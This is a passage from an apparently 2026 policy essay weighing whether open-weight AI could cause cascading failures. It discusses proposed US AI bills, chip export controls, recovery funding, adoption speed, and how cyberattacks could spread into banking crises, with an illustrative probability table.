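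In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would require independent audits and public reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's "Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House". The News International reports that it would also let the government stop the deployment of dangerous models. A revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's December article "The strongest AI bills yet". The article also covers two other major proposals: one would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the other would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three was law as of December 4.

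Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated. The bill would cover developers of very large models only if the developer has annual AI revenue above $500 million or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A federal judge could halt a model if there was a foreseeable danger that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure over 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, so ordinary fraud, spam and job losses would not count.

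The developer of a closed model could obey such an order by shutting down the service, but for an open-weight model the order would have to come before the developer published the weights.

### Chips and repairs

Controls on exporting advanced chips to China target premise 1 by slowing the training of future models. Amodei argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the US without American chips. If the controls increased the lag of open-weight models behind the best closed ones from six months to twelve, defenders with access to those closed models would have six more months to find and fix flaws.

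Chip controls can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing weights it has already trained, as Commey notes. Labs can also evade the controls by using smuggled chips, or partly make up for a shortage through distillation. The controls cost American companies sales and encourage China to develop its own chips. US policy has also been inconsistent. In January 2026, the government went from generally refusing sales of Nvidia's powerful H200-class chips to China to deciding case by case.

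These measures do little about premise 2 or the loss of wages in premise 5, because a company that can't get an open-weight model can give the same work and decisions to a closed one.

Funding for repair and recovery targets the last part of premise 4, the step from a successful attack to a lasting failure. The money could pay for backups, spare equipment, manual fallbacks and people to install fixes. Unlike the other remedies, it would help regardless of whether an outage came from an open model, a closed model or a faulty update. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that whether releasing a model is an acceptable risk can depend on how well a society recovers from attacks.

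Better backups still help when attackers break the law or move abroad, but attackers can look for organisations that haven't received funding for them. If a government split $1 billion equally among 5,000 hospitals, each would get $200,000, which might pay for one security engineer for a year. The hospitals would need more money the next year, and politicians might be tempted to cut the funding if nothing had gone wrong.

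In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks reports of flaws found with AI and passes them on to government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It has begun taking reports, according to Commey, but the announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone fixes the flaws.

Some preparation costs much less. Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare before an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run on their own servers. Commey suggests that providers of closed models could create an emergency mode for approved investigators, with detailed logs and a review afterwards. Either measure would help the next victim avoid delays from safety filters during an attack.

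## Whether the failures would be fast and set one another off

Backups and repair crews help only if people have time to use them. Premise 6 is that they won't have time, because open-source AI will bring change faster than institutions can respond. Whether that is true depends on three speeds that are easy to confuse: how fast models improve, how fast organisations adopt them, and how fast institutions repair damage and change how they work.

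### Fast models, slower adoption

Models have improved faster than almost anyone expected. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting world events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took 6 to 18 months. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, which AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science.

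Adoption also beat the forecasts, but it is still low. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7 percent. Todd had predicted 12 percent by 2027. If the share doubled every two years, AI would be helping with nearly half of all tasks at the end of 2031, though helping with a task is much less than taking it over. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

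In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor broadly predicted that AI would progress quickly but affect the economy slowly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They argue that the invention of a method, the building of products with it and the spread of those products each have their own pace. Where mistakes are dangerous, they expect adoption to lag decades behind what AI can do.

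Many early electric factories, for example, replaced one big steam engine with one big motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned buildings and jobs around many small motors. A review in Jotwell points out that more computing power does little to shorten this kind of delay. A hospital that buys an AI to prescribe drugs still has to test it on its own patients, agree with its insurer on who pays for mistakes, and retrain its doctors.

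People who expect faster change think AI will speed up its own development. According to Understanding AI, in the *AI 2027* scenario AI soon reaches human level, then rapidly improves itself and greatly accelerates science and economic growth. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in that scenario.

The two sides disagree most about whether AI can do the work of adoption itself. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI agent can use the same email and software as the worker it replaces, and write the code that connects it to the firm's systems. New firms could also start with AI, with no old habits to change. Adoption could therefore be much faster than it was for electricity. Delays that other people impose would remain, because a drug that AI designs in an afternoon still needs months or years of trials on patients. Even *ai is not normal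 technology*, a reply that predicts AI will change human life more than any earlier invention, accepts that adoption is slow where safety matters.

Knowing what a model can do also doesn't tell us much about what people will do with it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that many people expected AI to be manipulating elections by now, which has not happened, while AI companions surprised most observers.

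### Attackers don't need approval

Slow adoption is a strong objection to premise 2 and to premise 5's claim that wages would end, because both depend on organisations choosing to use AI. It is a much weaker objection to premise 4, because criminals don't need a regulator's permission or a year of trials, and they lose little if an agent fails nine times out of ten. The banks they attack are slower to adopt AI for defence.

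The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole, made a similar point in its *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026). AI lowers attackers' costs immediately, while defenders have to keep services running and meet legal duties. The ESRB expects the benefits for defence to arrive gradually over the next few years and risk to be higher in the meantime. In June it raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" (*Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system*, 2026).

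Institutions can sometimes respond very quickly. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Regulators closed the bank the next day, a Friday, and had guaranteed every deposit by Sunday evening. They could act that fast because a guarantee is only a promise to pay, which a government can make overnight.

Changing technology takes much longer. The European Central Bank (ECB) gave banks until October 31, 2026 just to submit plans against AI-assisted attacks, according to Cyprus Mail's *CBC urges stronger cyber resilience amid AI risks* (2026). Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that British guidance gives banks until the end of 2031 to move their most important systems to encryption that quantum computers can't break, and until the end of 2035 to move the rest. The Bank of England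 wants the most important firms to beat those dates. OpenAI and Anthropic are aiming for the first half of 2027. In early December, European authorities were still hearing calls for "quick and dirty" answers to an AI cyber crisis, according to Clancy's *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (2026).

### How one failure could cause another

Three officials of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Adrian, Gaidosch and Ravikumar (2026), describe how a cyberattack could become a financial crisis. An attack on software that many banks share hits several at once. People lose confidence, payments stop, and banks run short of cash and have to sell assets quickly, which lowers asset prices for everyone else.

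Suppose a healthy bank's app is down for three days. Its customers can't check that their money is still there, so when the app comes back, many of them move their savings elsewhere. The bank has to sell bonds at a loss to pay them. Customers of similar banks may then withdraw money in case their bank is next, which would spread the run to banks that nobody attacked. The ESRB adds that false rumours could make this worse.

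Something close to the first half of this sequence happened in November 2023, when ransomware hit the American brokerage arm of ICBC, China's largest bank. The firm couldn't settle its trades in US government bonds normally, and for a time it owed another bank $9 billion, far more than its capital. Staff reportedly sent trade details across Manhattan on a USB stick, the parent company put in money, and the bond market kept working.

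In May, the IMF officials said two things still limited the danger: advanced AI hacking tools were not widely available, and banks' specialised private software was harder to attack than open-source software. They expected both protections to weaken quickly. The first has already weakened, since open-weight models could exploit browser flaws by the autumn.

Defending against attacks can also stop services. The ESRB warned in June that a surge of urgent fixes could force banks to choose between staying exposed and installing them without enough testing. Morina (2026), in *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat*, reports that security agencies told organisations in October to update at once or take systems offline. According to one official account, rushed fixes then contributed to the November outages.

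A financial failure could in turn weaken security. Companies cut budgets after a market crash, and smaller security teams leave more flaws unfixed. A lab in financial trouble might also withdraw a closed model that defenders rely on, whereas an open-weight model would keep working. But budgets usually change over months, so this effect is too slow to turn a short crisis into a collapse. It matters more for governments already deep in debt.

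The third channel is shared technology, which can make firms fail together even if none of them affects another. Large technology companies are better at security than most banks, but many banks depend on the same few, according to the ECB's chapter in *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026) and Portfolio's *Az EKB szerint az AI felgyorsítja a kibertámadásokat* (2026). About a fifth of major incidents at eurozone banks between January 2025 and September 2026 began at outside suppliers. Malicious acts caused a relatively small share, and most of those did little damage, according to CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026).

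AI models could become another shared supplier. If hundreds of investment funds ran trading agents on the same open-weight model, one convincing false headline could make them all sell in the same minute.

### What happened when several shocks came together

Autumn 2026 partly tested these channels, with a flaw in much of the web's software, a series of outages and a steep fall in AI shares all within about six weeks. Companies in the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week of November, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. But in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England judged on November 26 that the effects on other markets had been limited and that the UK's financial system had been resilient.

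This is good evidence that such shocks don't automatically set one another off, though the outages were short and no country lost its payment system. The Bank also warned that AI companies' borrowing is linking markets more closely, and that several weaknesses are now more likely to cause trouble at the same time. In a larger stock market fall, investors who had borrowed to buy shares might have to sell government bonds to repay their loans.

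The ESRB also thinks that cyberattacks, a fall in American AI shares and trouble with public debt could strike together, but it considers Europe's economy and financial system resilient, according to Newsit's *ESRB*. The ECB calls eurozone banks "well positioned" to absorb shocks and is more worried about investment funds and other firms outside banking, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). It also names competition from cheaper AI models as a threat to share prices, and open-weight models are one source of that competition. In August, the Financial Stability Board, which advises the largest economies, called cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" and told firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption, according to Martin's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (2026).

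### The brakes

Banks can survive very large financial losses. The Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test estimated what would happen to 22 large American banks if unemployment rose to 10 percent and share prices fell by half, a scenario about as bad as Citrini's fictional crisis. Together the banks would lose about $550 billion. Their capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, would fall from 13.4 to 11.6 percent of their risk-weighted assets, and all 22 would stay above the required minimum.

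But such a test assumes that the banks' computers work. The Bank of England will include frontier AI in a 2027 test of how financial firms restore their services, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). In a survey, 88 percent of responding firms expected AI's hacking ability to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The industry rehearsed the loss of a global cloud provider in October, and the authorities planned a December exercise with several AI incidents at once. Firms' recovery times in these exercises are more relevant to the collapse claim than the amount of capital they hold.

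Several brakes already exist:

- **Deposit insurance** covers $250,000 per customer at each American bank and €100,000 in the EU, so most households have no reason to join a run. It does less for companies with larger balances.
- **Trading halts** give investors time to check a rumour. American share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent, and again at 13 percent. At 20 percent it stops for the day.
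- **Central bank lending** lets a bank borrow against good assets instead of selling them in a hurry.
- **Backups and manual fallbacks** keep some services running. A bank with a clean copy of last night's balances can reopen and sort out one day's missing payments, but a bank without one can't tell who owns what.

The first three brakes address fear and shortages of money. They can stop a run within days, but they can't restore a deleted database, and customers who can't reach their accounts can't buy food even if their deposits are insured. The ECB therefore suggests that banks' customers keep enough cash on hand. If engineers restore payments within a few days, the financial brakes will probably work. If the outage lasted several weeks, people and businesses would run short of money, and guarantees couldn't get it to them.

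### Multiplying the chances

The table shows one possible route from an attack to a collapse. Each step has a 50 percent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Step | Chance of getting this far | If it stops here |
|---|---|---|
| An attack stops a major payment provider across a country | 50% | Disruption |
| Backups fail to take over within a week | 25% | Crisis |
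| Customers run on banks that nobody attacked | 12.5% | Crisis |
| Guarantees and central bank lending don't stop the run | 6.3% | Crisis |
| Repeated repairs fail for months | 3.1% | Collapse |

If each of five steps seems 50 percent likely once the previous steps have happened, the chain ends in collapse only about 3 percent of the time. This calculation doesn't have to assume that the steps are independent, as the earlier one with six premises did.

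The result depends heavily on the guesses. It falls to 1 percent if every step is given 40 percent, and rises to almost 8 percent if every step is given 60 percent. Someone could also make collapse look nearly impossible by splitting the same events into ten steps and giving each 50 percent, which yields 0.1 percent. But smaller steps should usually have higher chances, since each follows more easily from the last.

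The 3 percent also covers only one route to collapse. A worm, an attack on the power grid or a faulty update could cause one too. If four independent routes each had a 3.1 percent chance of leading to collapse, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 12 percent. That figure would be lower if the same events tended to start or stop several routes at once.

Finally, the chance of a crisis can be high even when the chance of collapse is low. In the table, a crisis or worse has a 25 percent chance, eight times that of a collapse. If better guarantees and faster lending cut the chance of the fourth step from 50 to 10 percent, the chance of collapse would fall to 0.6 percent. The chance of at least a crisis would still be 25 percent, because those measures take effect only after payments have been down for a week.
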